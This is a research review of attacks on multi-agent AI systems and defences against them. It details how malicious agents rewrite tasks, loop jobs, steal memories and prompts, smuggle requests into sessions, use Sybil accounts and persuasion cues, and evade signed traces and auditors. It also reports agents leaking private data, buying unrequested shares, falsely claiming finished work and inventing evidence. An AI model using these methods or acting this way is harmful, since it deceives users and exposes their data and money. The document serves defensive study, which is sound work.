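Laws and colleagues tested five ways a malicious agent can make the system return a wrong answer. The agent can give the user a false answer itself or tell another agent to give one. It can pass on a false intermediate result, or alter the list of work that earlier agents completed. It can also rewrite the user's original task. Every later agent then solves the wrong problem, and the false answer usually comes from an honest agent.

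The table covers only runs that the team solved when no attacker was present, 91 for gpt-6.1-sol and 38 for Qwen. The "reached" columns give the percentage of these runs in which the job reached the malicious agent. The "success" columns give the attack success rate among the runs that reached it. The "overall" columns multiply the two to give the percentage of all these runs that the attack spoils.

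| Attack | gpt-6.1-sol: reached | Success | Overall | Qwen: reached | Success | Overall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Answering falsely | 71 | 100 | 71 | 61 | 100 | 61 |
| Telling another agent to answer falsely | 73 | 86 | 63 | 58 | 91 | 53 |
| Passing on a false intermediate result | 71 | 46 | 33 | 55 | 86 | 47 |
| Rewriting the task | 69 | 100 | 69 | 50 | 100 | 50 |
| Altering the completed work | 74 | 43 | 32 | 66 | 56 | 37 |

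In the false intermediate result attack with gpt-6.1-sol, about 65 of the 91 runs reached the malicious agent, and about 30 of those failed. The attack success rate is 46% because it counts only runs that reached the attacker, but the user loses about 33% of the tasks that the team would otherwise have solved. The "up to 100% task failure" in the paper's summary is also a rate among runs that reached the attacker. In a larger collective with many suitable agents, the attacker would probably receive a smaller share of jobs, though it could try to get more by exaggerating its capabilities, as false agent cards do.

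Qwen, the weaker model, was less vulnerable to task rewriting, which spoiled 50% of its otherwise solved runs compared with 69% for gpt-6.1-sol. Qwen's agents tended to finish too early, so fewer jobs reached the attacker. But Qwen was much worse at recovering from a false intermediate result. Qwen's rates are based on only about 19 to 25 runs each, and some of the failures may be unrelated to the attack, because a team that solves 38 runs out of 100 won't necessarily solve the same ones on a second try.

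*On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2024) describes tests with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o in which faulty agents reduced accuracy by 23.7% in chains, 10.5% in groups of equals and 5.5% in hierarchies. The suggested reason is that an agent at the top of a hierarchy sees several versions of an answer and can discard a bad one, while the next agent in a chain sees only one.

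### Handovers that waste time and money

An attacker may instead want to make the job slow and expensive. Laws and colleagues tested four such attacks, three of which misuse delegation. The malicious agent can always pass the job to the least capable agent available. It can send the job in circles by asking each recipient to return it. It can declare itself coordinator by editing the original task to require that all work come back to it and that only it finish the job. The fourth attack pads the task with a lot of extra text, which every later agent has to read.

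The table gives the results for gpt-6.1-sol in runs that reached the attacker. All figures except accuracy are multiples of the averages for honest runs, which were 2.9 steps, 45 seconds and about 24,000 input tokens.

| Attack | Steps | Time | Input tokens | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Least capable agent | 6.7× | 2.7× | 3.7× | 74 |
| Sending in circles | 12.3× | 2.4× | 3.5× | 82 |
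| Self-appointed coordinator | 12.3× | 2.7× | 5.8× | 79 |
| Padding | 1.4× | 1.3× | 7.7× | 84 |

A job that normally takes three steps took about 36 when the malicious agent sent it in circles or made itself coordinator. The user would have noticed much less, because most of the extra steps were short and the answer was still correct about four times in five. It arrived after about two minutes instead of 45 seconds. The coordinator attack raised the input to about 142,000 tokens, and the honest agents' owners paid for much of it. Padding costs the attacker even less, because the attacker writes the text once and others pay to process it.

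Always choosing the least capable agent is the hardest of these attacks to recognise from a single message. The malicious agent only makes a poor choice that the system allows, as honest agents sometimes do, without lying or giving improper instructions. Yet this attack reduced gpt-6.1-sol's accuracy more than the other three did. Qwen's accuracy was slightly higher under it, at 43% compared with 38%, probably because the extra steps gave agents that usually stopped too soon more chances to share their facts.

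Yang and colleagues' published design should prevent endless circling, because its algorithm stops when a task returns to an agent that has already had it. Thirty-six steps among four agents would be impossible under that rule, so the tested system must have let tasks return. Laws and colleagues' model explicitly allows returns, since one agent often handles several steps of a task. A cap of perhaps ten steps would limit the computation per task without forbidding returns. But it would also end some attacked tasks that would have finished correctly, giving an attacker a simple way to make them fail.

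### Stealing from other agents' memories

The remaining attacks try to extract information from the other agents instead of interfering with the job. When the malicious agent asked one agent for its stored jobs, gpt-6.1-sol disclosed 94% of them and Qwen 55%. Asking every agent in turn gave almost the same rates. Qwen's rate was lower mainly because it refused more often; when it complied, it returned about as many entries as gpt-6.1-sol.

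These percentages measure how closely the stolen text matches the real memories, word for word. They cover only the few past jobs that the target's software had retrieved as relevant to the current one. An attacker could presumably collect more by varying the subject of its requests. The memories in this test were benchmark problems, not personal data. However, agents in the tests of malicious tools disclosed personal details despite instructions to protect them, so there is little reason to rely on a model being more careful with a passport number.

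Requests for an agent's standing instructions recovered only 1% of the text from gpt-6.1-sol and 33% from Qwen. Laws and colleagues think gpt-6.1-sol's developer trained it to refuse such requests. It seems to share details of past jobs more readily, perhaps because doing so looks like ordinary cooperation. Requests for the name of the underlying model were more successful, with a 66% match for gpt-6.1-sol and 52% for Qwen. The agents often gave the right model family but the wrong version.

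The user would have little reason to suspect any of this, because the gpt-6.1-sol teams still answered correctly in 83% to 90% of runs and took at most 1.3 times as long.

### A signed record of every handover

Authenticated delegation and SAGA limit who may take part in a job, but an authorised agent can still do the job dishonestly. *PANDA* (Laws and Nita-Rotaru, 2026) describes a decentralised system with a similar gap. An existing member checks each new agent's identity by some outside means, then signs a certificate vouching for it. Each agent trusts those it can reach through a chosen number of these certificates. PANDA can also give the same subtask to several agents, but it accepts the first successful response, so this helps when an agent crashes but not when one deliberately returns a false result.

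Agents could sign every message they send to show who wrote it. But separate signatures don't show which earlier message an agent was responding to, or whether someone removed a step in between. Laws and colleagues propose a verified execution trace, which links the messages with hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a text. Changing one letter changes the hash, and nobody has a practical way to find two texts with the same hash.

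The protocol works as follows:

1. The user gives the task a unique number, a deadline and a list of agents allowed to work on it, signs all of this, and sends it to the first agent.
2. That agent does its part and writes a message with its result, the remaining work and the name of the next agent. The message repeats the task number, deadline and list, and adds the time, the step number and the hash of the previous message.
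3. The agent signs the message, adds it to the trace and sends the whole trace to the next agent.
4. The next agent checks the signatures and hashes, and checks that the message names it as the recipient. It compares the task number, deadline and list with the user's signed original. It also checks that the deadline hasn't passed and that it hasn't already accepted this step. If any check fails, it rejects the job.
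5. The last agent signs the answer and sends it to the user with the complete trace, which the user can give to an auditor.

Suppose the flight agent passes the Lisbon job to a tour agent, which passes it to a dishonest hotel agent. If the hotel agent changes the tour agent's result, the tour agent's signature no longer matches. If it removes the tour agent's message, the flight agent's message still names the tour agent as next in line, so the gap is visible. Laws and colleagues prove that nobody can alter an honest agent's message, or swap the message before it, without forging a signature or finding two texts with the same hash.

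An agent can check every signature in the trace or only the last sender's. Both take milliseconds, while a job takes the models 45 seconds or more, so Laws and colleagues recommend checking every signature. With full checking, honest agents detect four of the thirteen attacks while the job is still running. These four, which all change text that someone else has signed, are rewriting the task, altering completed work, padding the task, and claiming to be coordinator.

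An attacker who knew about the protocol could probably avoid this in at least two cases. It could leave the signed task unchanged and put the padding, or the claim to be coordinator, in its own description of the remaining work. Every agent is allowed to write that description, so the signature would be valid and the next agent would accept it. Laws and colleagues took their test traces from the attacks on the undefended system, where the attackers had no reason to adapt.

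The protocol also makes it harder to limit what each agent learns. The hotel agent needs only a name and two dates, but it receives everything that earlier agents wrote. The unprotected system also passes completed work along with the job, but there an agent could delete a passport number from an earlier message. With signatures, the next agent would treat that deletion as tampering.

### How the auditor assigns blame

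The auditor first reruns the checks on the whole trace in ordinary code. A failed check can't always identify one culprit. If the hotel agent rejects a message for an invalid signature, either the flight agent sent a bad message or the hotel agent is making a false accusation, so the auditor blames both. If one agent keeps appearing in such disputes with different partners, a reputation system could eventually single it out.

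When a job misses its deadline, the auditor collects every agent's copy of the trace, takes the longest valid one, and blames the sender and intended recipient of its last message. Laws and colleagues prove that at least one of the two is malicious, assuming that messages between honest agents always arrive and honest agents always respond in time. On a real network, an honest agent that crashed would look the same as a malicious agent that deliberately dropped the job.

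If all the checks pass, a language model looks for dishonest behaviour that the protocol allows. Software first removes the signatures. For each step, it then lists the work the agent received, the part it kept, its result and what it passed on, along with a running count of steps and the total time. The model, gpt-6.1-sol in these tests, reads the list and names one agent as malicious. This takes about three seconds.

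Averaged over the thirteen attacks, the malicious agent was among those blamed 98% of the time (recall). Precision, the attacker's share of the blame, averaged 83%. A case scores 100% if the auditor blames only the attacker, 50% if it blames the attacker and one other agent, and zero if it misses the attacker. Precision is lower than recall only because honest agents detect four of the attacks during the job, and each of those leaves two agents under suspicion. For the other nine, where the auditor blames a single agent, recall and precision both average 97%.

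The wording of the model's instructions mattered a great deal. Laws and colleagues compared three versions on seven attacks. The first, lightly adapted from a prompt in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025), asks who made the mistake that led to a wrong answer. The second states that one agent is an adversary and describes the three possible aims. The third also lists the specific attacks. The table gives recall in per cent.

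| Attack | Who made the mistake? | Who is the adversary? | Adversary, with list of attacks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Answering falsely | 94 | 100 | 100 |
| Telling another agent to answer falsely | 92 | 99 | 99 |
| Passing on a false intermediate result | 49 | 83 | 88 |
| Choosing the least capable agent | 30 | 92 | 92 |
| Sending in circles | 94 | 100 | 100 |
| Taking one agent's memories | 14 | 100 | 100 |
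| Taking every agent's memories | 78 | 100 | 100 |
| Average | 64 | 96 | 97 |

Much of the gain comes from asking a suitable question. An agent that steals another's memories hasn't made a mistake that leads to a wrong answer, and the answer is usually right. When asked which agent had made such a mistake, the model named the thief only 14% of the time, below the 25% expected from picking one of the four agents at random. Listing the attacks added little, which suggests the auditor might also recognise attacks outside the list, though nobody tested this.

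Finding the cause of ordinary failures is much harder. The best method in Zhang and colleagues' 2025 tests identified the responsible agent 53.5% of the time and the decisive step 14.2% of the time. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave models complete records of 220 failures, including what each agent had received, and the figures rose to 65.9% for the agent and 30.3% for the step. The attacks in HiddenBench are easier to attribute because the honest runs are about three steps long, no more than four agents take part, and the malicious agent has one of three known aims. A 50-step job with an honest misunderstanding in the middle would be a better test of whether the 98% result holds for ordinary failures.

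### When nobody is guilty

Laws and colleagues ran the protocol on honest jobs only to time it. They didn't give those traces to the auditor, so they report no false-positive rate alongside the 98%. In the prompt, they tell the auditor that exactly one agent is an adversary and that it must choose someone even if none looks malicious. The auditor would therefore accuse an innocent agent in every honest trace that passed the earlier checks.

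They defend this by suggesting that users run the audit only after a warning sign, such as a wrong answer, an unusually slow job or a leak. But honest teams make mistakes too. Suppose a company runs 1,000 jobs on gpt-6.1-sol, and a malicious agent causes a wrong answer in ten of them. If the other 990 fail at the 9% rate of honest runs in the study, that adds about 89 wrong answers. If the company audits all 99, the auditor correctly names the attacker in nearly all of the ten attacked jobs and accuses an honest agent in each of the other 89, so about nine in ten accusations are false.

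Allowing the model to answer "nobody" may not be enough to prevent false blame. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) tested language models as judges of simulated robot accidents in which no one was at fault. The judges blamed someone in every run, even though the prompt offered "none" as an answer. The main model was Qwen2.5-72B, which is now old, so a current model might do better.

Auditors can be tested for false alarms, however. In *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces*, Zhang, Yang and Xu (2026) tested a system designed to stop harmful actions before they happen. They used Claude Sonnet 5.5 to judge each action in recorded workplace tasks, and the system flagged 81.5% of the unsafe runs and 11.8% of the safe ones. A cheaper version, in which simple rules choose which actions to examine, flagged 72.8% of the unsafe runs and 5.9% of the safe ones. The rates varied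 between sets of tasks, and on another set the cheaper version flagged 24.2% of safe runs. Zhang and colleagues also counted a refusal by the model's provider to process the text as an alarm, and some detections occurred only for that reason.

The company in the example could first use such an auditor to decide whether anything malicious had happened. If the rates of 81.5% and 11.8% held, the auditor would flag about eight of the ten attacked jobs and ten or eleven of the 89 honest failures. Fewer than half of the remaining accusations would be correct, but that is far better than one in ten without the auditor. The true figures could be worse, because an honest run that failed may look more suspicious than one that went well.

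A single culprit is also the wrong answer to some failures. Du and Chen grade responsibility with a formula from the theory of causation:

responsibility = 1 / (|*X*| + |*W*|)

*X* is a smallest set of messages whose change would have prevented the harm, *W* is the set of other messages the test must hold fixed, and the bars denote the number of messages in each set. Suppose two agents each report a false hotel price, and either report alone would have caused the wrong booking. Both reports would have to change to prevent it, so *X* contains two messages, *W* is empty, and each agent has a responsibility of ½.

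An auditor that relies on causation alone can also blame an honest agent. Du and Chen describe an attacker that behaves properly unless a particular honest agent has sent a message, and then does harm while citing that message as its reason. The harm wouldn't have happened without the message, so a purely causal test would implicate the honest agent. Their system, Audita, therefore finds an agent culpable only if its own recorded conduct also broke a duty written down beforehand. Laws and colleagues' auditor has no such safeguard. It also reads text that the attacker wrote, and they didn't test an attacker that tried to incriminate another agent or inject instructions into the auditor.

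### What a valid trace can miss

The trace contains each agent's own account of its work. If the hotel agent writes that it compared twelve hotels when it looked at one, its signature proves only that it wrote the claim. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this problem using the software that runs an agent and keeps its log. They made the software omit a reply from the log in 14 runs and invent a sentence in another 14. The log's hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs, because the log was false from the start and nobody had changed it since.

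A second record kept by someone else helps reveal altered logs. Dai and colleagues kept a separate log of what passed between the model and the software around it, and compared the two. On one set of runs, this revealed 64 of 66 alterations and flagged none of 84 unaltered logs. Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, argue more generally that nobody can confirm that an agent followed a rule using only records written by the agent and its operator, because either may have left out a violation. In a hop-by-hop system, both parties to a handover already hold a copy of the message. Work that an agent does alone has no second record unless an outside service, such as the hotel's booking system or the card company, keeps one.

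A malicious agent can also act outside the chain. The auditor caught the memory thefts because the requests and replies were part of the job. If a hotel agent copies the employee's passport number from the trace and sends it to a criminal, no entry records the transfer.

Laws and colleagues assume throughout that malicious agents don't cooperate. Suppose a dishonest flight agent passes the job to an honest tour agent, which passes it to a dishonest hotel agent. The two dishonest agents could discard the tour agent's step by having the flight agent sign a new version of its message, addressed directly to the hotel agent. The resulting trace would pass every check. To discover this, the auditor would have to ask the tour agent for its copy of the original message. Two different messages from the flight agent for the same step would prove that the flight agent cheated, but they wouldn't incriminate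 the hotel agent.

The guarantees also depend on agents keeping their signing keys secret. *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) considers a thief who steals an agent's key and wants to claim falsely that a reputable agent gave it a job. Of the three record formats compared, only the one that requires both agents to sign the handover prevents this. The verified execution trace offers similar protection, because the sender signs a message that names the recipient. The trace doesn't help once a real job reaches the agent whose key was stolen, because the thief can then sign false results in that agent's name and the auditor will blame that agent.

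For nine of the thirteen attacks, the auditor identifies the malicious agent only after the job is over. By then the memories have leaked and the honest agents' owners have paid for the extra tokens. A false answer does less harm if the user checks the trace before acting on it, and the check adds only three seconds to a 45-second job. An employee could have every itinerary audited before paying for a non-refundable ticket. The auditor would then need to clear honest chains reliably, because most of the chains it examined would be honest.

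## A remote agent that deceives another over several messages

In a hop-by-hop chain, a malicious agent can usually send the next agent only one message each time the job reaches it. A remote agent that keeps a conversation open can send several and read each reply before writing the next. In October 2025, Unit 42, the threat research team at Palo Alto Networks, showed how an agent with a legitimate task could use such a conversation to steal data and trigger a share purchase. The team named the attack "agent session smuggling".

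### Extra requests inside an open session

A2A sessions are stateful, meaning the agents remember earlier messages in the same conversation. Many tasks need this. A hotel agent working on the Lisbon trip may have to ask whether the employee wants breakfast, and her assistant must know which booking the question is about. But a hostile hotel agent could also ask two sensible questions, then one about her other travel plans, and finish with an ordinary confirmation. Unit 42 doesn't consider this a flaw in A2A. Any system whose agents hold conversations could have the same problem, though the risk is lower where one administrator controls every agent.

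In both of the team's demonstrations, a user talked to a financial assistant, which passed requests for market research to an outside research assistant. In the first, the user retrieved an investment portfolio and then asked for news about the AI market. The research assistant accepted the job and asked a series of harmless-looking clarifying questions. In answering them, the financial assistant disclosed its standing instructions, its tools and the inputs they take, and its whole conversation with the user. The research assistant then delivered the news. In the financial assistant's activity log, the original query is in row 10, the attack is in rows 11 to 27, and the final answer is in row 28.

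In the second demonstration, the research assistant added requirements to the same kind of job, and the financial assistant bought ten shares the user hadn't asked for. The attacker had to know that the financial assistant could buy shares, but the first attack would have revealed that.

The test used a developer interface that displayed every internal step. An ordinary chatbot would probably have shown only the news summary the user had asked for, so nothing would have looked wrong until the shares appeared in the account.

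### What a conversation adds to a planted instruction

Unlike someone who plants an instruction in a hotel review, a remote agent can find out what tools the other agent has and try a different request if one fails. Unit 42 argues that a remote agent can also build false trust over several exchanges, but the team reported no success rates and didn't compare attacks that use a conversation with attacks that use a single message.

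*SEA* (He, Han and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on what an attacker gains by escalating gradually. In its benchmark, a model plays a con artist who messages an agent that has simulated payment, shopping and work apps. The con artist follows an attack plan written by people and poses as someone the user knows or would obey, not as a partner agent. It might ask for ¥50 to cover a registration fee, then work up to ¥3,000 or more. Agents often judged each request separately and missed the growing total. On the Chinese tasks, the share of conversations that ended in an unauthorised payment or a leak of sensitive information ranged from 16.9% for GPT-6 to 84.3% for the small model Qwen3-8B.

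The researchers then had the con artist add blunt commands to the same conversations, such as an order to ignore safety rules. The success rate rose for eight of the eleven models, but the average loss fell for nine. Qwen3-8B gave in about as often as before, yet its average loss fell from ¥3,536 to ¥891. According to He and colleagues, the commands cut the gradual escalation short because an agent either paid a small sum quickly or refused outright. Gradual escalation seems to increase the amount an attacker takes more reliably than it increases the success rate.

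There is less evidence that adapting to replies helps an attacker. In *Agent-to-Agent Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web* (Boots, 2026), agents prepared briefings together while a hostile agent pressed for actions that the user hadn't authorised, such as publication. In each of 30 matched pairs of runs, the hostile agent adjusted its messages to the replies in one run and sent fixed messages in the other. The agent under attack broke a rule about evidence or permission in every run, so the comparison could not show any advantage from adapting. All the agents ran on one small model, Qwen3-4B.

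### The proposed defences and the evidence for them

Unit 42 recommends several defences, but reports no tests of them. It considers human approval through a separate channel the most effective. Before an agent does something sensitive, ordinary software pauses it and asks the user for approval through a fixed part of the screen or a phone notification, neither of which the model can reword. This should stop the share purchase if the user reads the request. It would stop the first attack only if the software also treated replies to an outside agent as sensitive, because the agent disclosed the data in ordinary messages. Withholding the portfolio conversation from the part of the system that talks to outsiders would protect it better.

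Software has to force the pause, because agents seldom check claims on their own. In the SEA tests, the models made on average only about 14.5% of the checks the situation called for, such as phoning a relative to confirm a story. Attacks succeeded much more often at the difficulty level where no such check was possible, so He and colleagues conclude that access to verification is the main defence. But the attacker also knew far more about the user at that level, which may explain much of the increase, since removing the option to check makes little difference to agents that rarely use it.

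In the second defence, which Unit 42 calls context grounding, the client agent records the purpose of the user's request, compares each message from the remote agent with it, and ends the session if the conversation drifts off topic. An instruction to buy shares when the user asked for news might well end the session. Clarifying questions might not, since they are supposed to concern the task. An attacker who can see which questions get answers can also stay close to the subject.

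Boots tested a check on permission, which is more precise than a check on topic. In 80 attacked briefings, agents made unauthorised requests 47.5% of the time. The rate was 15% when they also received trusted checks of the evidence, the user's actual permissions, and instructions to compare requests with both. They completed all 80 briefings without an attack, including 40 that required an action the user had approved. Boots tested these measures together, so their separate effects are unknown. Ordinary code that compared each request with the user's permissions blocked every remaining unauthorised request.

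Unit 42's third defence is to verify each agent's identity, for instance with signed agent cards. This prevents impersonation, but a verified agent can still deceive its partner. In Boots's experiment, software had authenticated every agent, including the hostile one, before any of these failures occurred. Adding information about where each report came from made the results worse, with unauthorised requests in 76.25% of attacked briefings. Boots couldn't establish why.

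Developers can also tell the model to be careful. In the Chinese SEA tests, a safety prompt reduced the success rate of attacks on GPT-5.4 from 18.1% to 0.6%, but the rate rose to 45% when the con artist added blunt commands. GPT-5.4 also refused 55% of legitimate requests with the prompt, compared with 45% without it. GLM-5 became safer too, but more often falsely claimed to have taken an action, such as calling the police. Training worked better for Qwen3-8B. After it practiced against simulated con artists, the success rate of attacks on it fell from 84.3% to 38.8%, and it completed 87.5% of legitimate requests, usually after checking them.

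### A live network of more than 100 agents

Unit 42's demonstrations involved one dishonest agent and one victim. Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes attacks on an internal platform where more than 100 agents interacted over several weeks. Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Each agent ran on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 or a version of GPT-5, and acted for a particular person. A timer activated each agent every few minutes, so it could work without prompting.

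The agents could post in a public forum, send private messages, arrange meetings, pay one another and trade in a marketplace. They voted on each other's posts, and an agent with a poor reputation lost access to some tools. The platform limited tool use and made agents wait 30 minutes between posts. By the time of the attacks, the agents had built reputations and a history of dealings with one another.

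In the most elaborate attack, the researchers registered three accounts with official-sounding names, using only the standard sign-up. Each account privately messaged the same agent about a nonexistent audit, in different words, and named the other two as independent auditors who could confirm it. An agent that tried to verify the story with those accounts would therefore still be talking to the attacker. Security researchers call it a Sybil attack when one party uses several false identities.

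Many agents complied. One received messages from all three accounts within eight seconds and replied with the names of five agents it had corresponded with, a summary of each conversation, and the times and numbers of messages. Another ran a function that added the attacker's text to its own standing instructions, where the text could influence its later work. One agent reported that it had already completed the audit, although the logs contained no record of it. Others refused. One of them replied that "a chorus is not a credential", meaning that several accounts making the same request did not prove they had the authority to make it.

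Microsoft Research doesn't say how many agents complied or refused, and it didn't test whether one official-looking account would have worked as well as three. A later experiment suggests it might have. In *Networked Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web*, Boots (2026) showed agents an unsupported claim from either several publishers or one, keeping the number of reports the same. The agents wrongly marked the claim as verified in 78.3% of cases with several publishers and 75.0% with one, a difference too small to show that the number of publishers mattered. But these publishers were honest services repeating a bad source, and the small model accepted most unsupported claims anyway. The false auditors in Microsoft's test also promised independent confirmation, which nobody did in Boots's experiment.

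### Messages that pass through unaware agents

The Microsoft team also obtained private data without contacting the agent that held it. They sent a single message to another agent, giving it the made-up job of helping the target agent settle in and asking it to report back. The go-between wrote its own friendly questionnaire rather than forwarding the message, and over five messages the target disclosed its user's disability accommodation, medical schedule, pharmacy and emergency contact. The go-between passed all of it to the attacker.

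A filter for the attacker's wording would have found nothing in the questionnaire, and the sender would have passed an identity check. The target received a request from a real colleague, the go-between, which had itself been asked to be helpful. Microsoft Research argues that only someone who can follow messages across the network could recognise the attack. The signed trace proposed for hop-by-hop systems would help only if it joined the two conversations into one record.

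In a further test, the attack did not need a particular go-between. The researchers sent one agent a message, presented as a relay game, that asked it to disclose its user's wallet data and pass the instructions to another agent of its choice. The message reached all six agents in the test group, and each disclosed the data. It then returned to the first agent and kept circulating until the agents reached their action limits. In total, it circulated for more than twelve minutes and led to more than 100 model calls, which the agents' users would have paid for.

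In another case, the researchers induced a reputable agent to post a false warning that a third agent was behaving suspiciously, then nudged a few others to support it, without posting anything from the attacker's own account. The warning drew 299 comments from 42 agents, and some of the agents invented further evidence. An agent that called the thread a witch hunt received more downvotes than upvotes.

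*Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026), a simulation study of how opinions spread between agents, suggests that such influence is hard to detect by reading messages. In 4,400 runs, one or two agents tried to change the others' views on a policy. Agents not assigned to persuade also passed on some of the influence, though less than the persuaders exerted directly. Agents whose measured views had shifted rarely said so. These are statistical associations, and the agents only exchanged social media posts, so the size of the effect may not carry over to agents that handle private data.

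Operators who discover a false report have to repair the work built on it. In Boots's second experiment, agents repaired 36 of 63 reports when the correction named the later reports that relied on the false one, but only 16 when it didn't. The same agents received a correction in both cases.

### Agents that warned the others

A few agents on Microsoft's platform became more cautious without specific instructions. One, which had only a general instruction to protect its user's private data, began posting regular warnings about suspicious content. Another wrote a manifesto on privacy that summarised the discussion following the attacks, and it became one of the forum's top posts. Other agents later used the manifesto's language when they refused attacks that had worked before, and some new agents read it before anyone attacked them.

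Microsoft Research says that this improved resistance across the network, but gives no success rates from before and after. The team also didn't run a similar network without the manifesto, so some agents might have refused the later attempts anyway. Relying on such warnings would be risky too, because the false accusation spread through the same forum in the form of a security warning, and the agents had no dependable way to tell useful warnings from malicious ones.

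The team proposed but didn't test safeguards, including limits on how far and how fast messages can travel, quarantine for suspicious messages, checks that apparently separate accounts are independent, and records of who told whom. Microsoft Research later contrasted the network results with its own marketplace experiment, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 was nearly immune to prompt injection, while even GPT-5 struggled in the network. Because both the model and the setting differ, the comparison can't show how much of the difficulty comes from the network.

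### Whether persuasion works on a model

The false auditors claimed authority and agreement, as human con artists do, so "social engineering" aptly describes the attacker's methods. The term explains the attack's success only if those social cues change what a model does. Testing this requires keeping the request the same while changing the cue.

*Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) was an early test of persuasion techniques on a language model. In 28,000 conversations, GPT-4o mini was asked to insult the user or explain how to make a restricted substance, with and without seven techniques identified by the psychologist Robert Cialdini. The techniques raised compliance from 33.3% to 72.0%. The study tested only one small model, and one of the two requests, insulting a user who asks for it, does little harm.

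Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) dealt with both problems in their larger follow-up, *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*. They tested Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, all set to reason before answering, in 126,000 conversations about making regulated substances. Compliance rose from 35.3% to 51.3%. The table gives the compliance rates for each technique in per cent, averaged over the three models.

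| Technique | Example of the cue | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Authority | A famous scientist asks instead of a stranger | 25 | 35 |
| Commitment | The model has already answered an easier question | 47 | 83 |
| Liking | The user praises the model | 19 | 26 |
| Reciprocity | The user has taken trouble to help the model | 24 | 31 |
| Scarcity | The system is about to restart | 54 | 63 |
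| Social proof | Many others look for the same thing | 57 | 76 |
| Unity | A family member asks instead of a stranger | 23 | 45 |

The increase was smaller than in 2025, and the models' written reasoning sometimes identified flattery. But every technique had some effect on every model. Meincke and colleagues suggest that models learn these responses from human writing, in which people defer to experts and keep their promises, and from training that rewards agreeable answers. They call these responses "parahuman" because they resemble human behaviour without requiring human feelings.

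Commitment had the largest effect, but it changed more than a social cue, because the model's earlier answer to a related question was in its context as an example to continue from. Boots controlled for this in a test with agents. In each of 60 pairs of runs, the recipient first agreed to help with a briefing within stated limits. The hostile agent later proposed an action the user hadn't authorised, and in one run of each pair it cited the earlier agreement as support. Citing it raised the rate of unauthorised requests from 43.3% to 96.7%, with the same history and permissions. However, in the other run the agent asked the recipient to consider the proposal "on its merits", which may have encouraged caution and widened the gap.

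Evidence for the effect of authority is weaker for agents. In Boots's test of unauthorised requests, agents made such requests in all 60 cases with a claim of authority and in all 60 without one. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) reports a gap of 35 percentage points between authoritative and neutral wording, but the *p*-value of 0.054 is just above the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance.

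Whether an injection uses a button or a link can matter more than which persuasion technique it uses. In *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*, Korgul, Yang and colleagues (2025) hid injections based on the same seven techniques in copies of popular websites. Success rates ranged from 13% on GPT-5 to 43% on DeepSeek-R1. Across all six models, social proof worked in about 32% of attempts and unity, the weakest technique, in about 18%. In a separate comparison on three models, agents clicked a malicious button 46% to 66% of the time and an equivalent link 6% to 9% of the time. Every injection used some persuasion technique, so the study can't show how much persuasion added. Unity, the weakest technique here, had the second-largest effect in the 2026 Wharton tests, so defenders can't rely on a fixed ranking of techniques.

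Resistance to deception and resistance to planted commands seem to be separate abilities. When the attacking agent in the SEA tests added blunt commands, the attack success rate rose from 18.1% to 68.8% against GPT-5.4 but fell from 35.0% to 15.6% against Claude Opus 4.6, apparently because the commands helped that model detect the attack. Operators therefore can't assume that an agent that scores well against prompt injection will also resist deception by a plausible colleague.

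The controlled tests justify treating social engineering as a real mechanism in language models, at least for appeals to earlier commitments. They don't show that it explains Unit 42's results or Microsoft's, because neither team ran the same attack without the social cues. The financial assistant may have answered its partner's questions because that was part of its job, without any trust having built up. In another of Boots's comparisons, the recipient made an unauthorised request in all 60 runs, even though the hostile agent had no earlier dealings with it and appealed to no agreement. Teaching an agent to recognise manipulation would do little to prevent failures like these, whereas the gate that checked permissions blocked them all.

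## Users deceived by their own compromised agents

Several of the defences described so far work only if a person notices that something is wrong. In Now Assist's supervised mode, for instance, a tool waits for its user to approve an action. In agent-mediated deception, an attacker compromises an agent, which then misleads its user. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 303 people worked with compromised agents and missed most of the attacks, even with warnings on the screen.

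Users have less reason to suspect a reply from their own compromised agent than a phishing email. An employee who is emailed an invoice she didn't ask for, perhaps from a sender she doesn't know, has reason to ask whether it is safe. If she has told her assistant to arrange a trip, she has already decided to rely on it, and she reads its reply to find out whether the job is done. Li and colleagues describe this as a shift from suspicion to delegation. The attacker also stays hidden, because the employee sees only her assistant's answer.

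This explanation is plausible, but the study can't confirm it because no participants received the same falsehoods by email. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of software risks, includes the problem in its list for agents as "Human-Agent Trust Exploitation", according to TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List*.

### Nine tasks with a compromised agent

Li and colleagues built a platform called HAT-Lab (Human-Agent Trust Laboratory), where people carry out realistic tasks with an agent that the researchers have compromised. They recruited participants through Prolific, an online study service, and kept 303 of 329 after checking the quality of their work. Of those kept, 87% used language models frequently or every day, and 39% worked in IT or other technical jobs. A tutorial encouraged participants to concentrate on the task so that they wouldn't expect a security test.

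| Task | Where the problem enters | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Write cover letters | Hidden text in a job advertisement | The letter contains an odd spelling |
| Choose a job candidate | Hidden text in a CV | The agent favours that candidate |
| Write a medical report | Hidden text in a depression questionnaire | The report gives a falsely high risk score |
| Assess a candidate's code | A comment in the code | The assessment is wrong |
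| Answer a question with sources | A web page | The agent stops searching and invents citations |
| Suggest a software library | A false guide in the agent's stored documents | The agent recommends a malicious package |
| Book a health appointment, then a flight | Details left over from the first booking | The flight booking mentions heart surgery |
| Answer emails | A hostile email | The agent sends out private data and deletes the evidence |
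| Compare ride services | A tool's description | The agent inflates a competitor's price |

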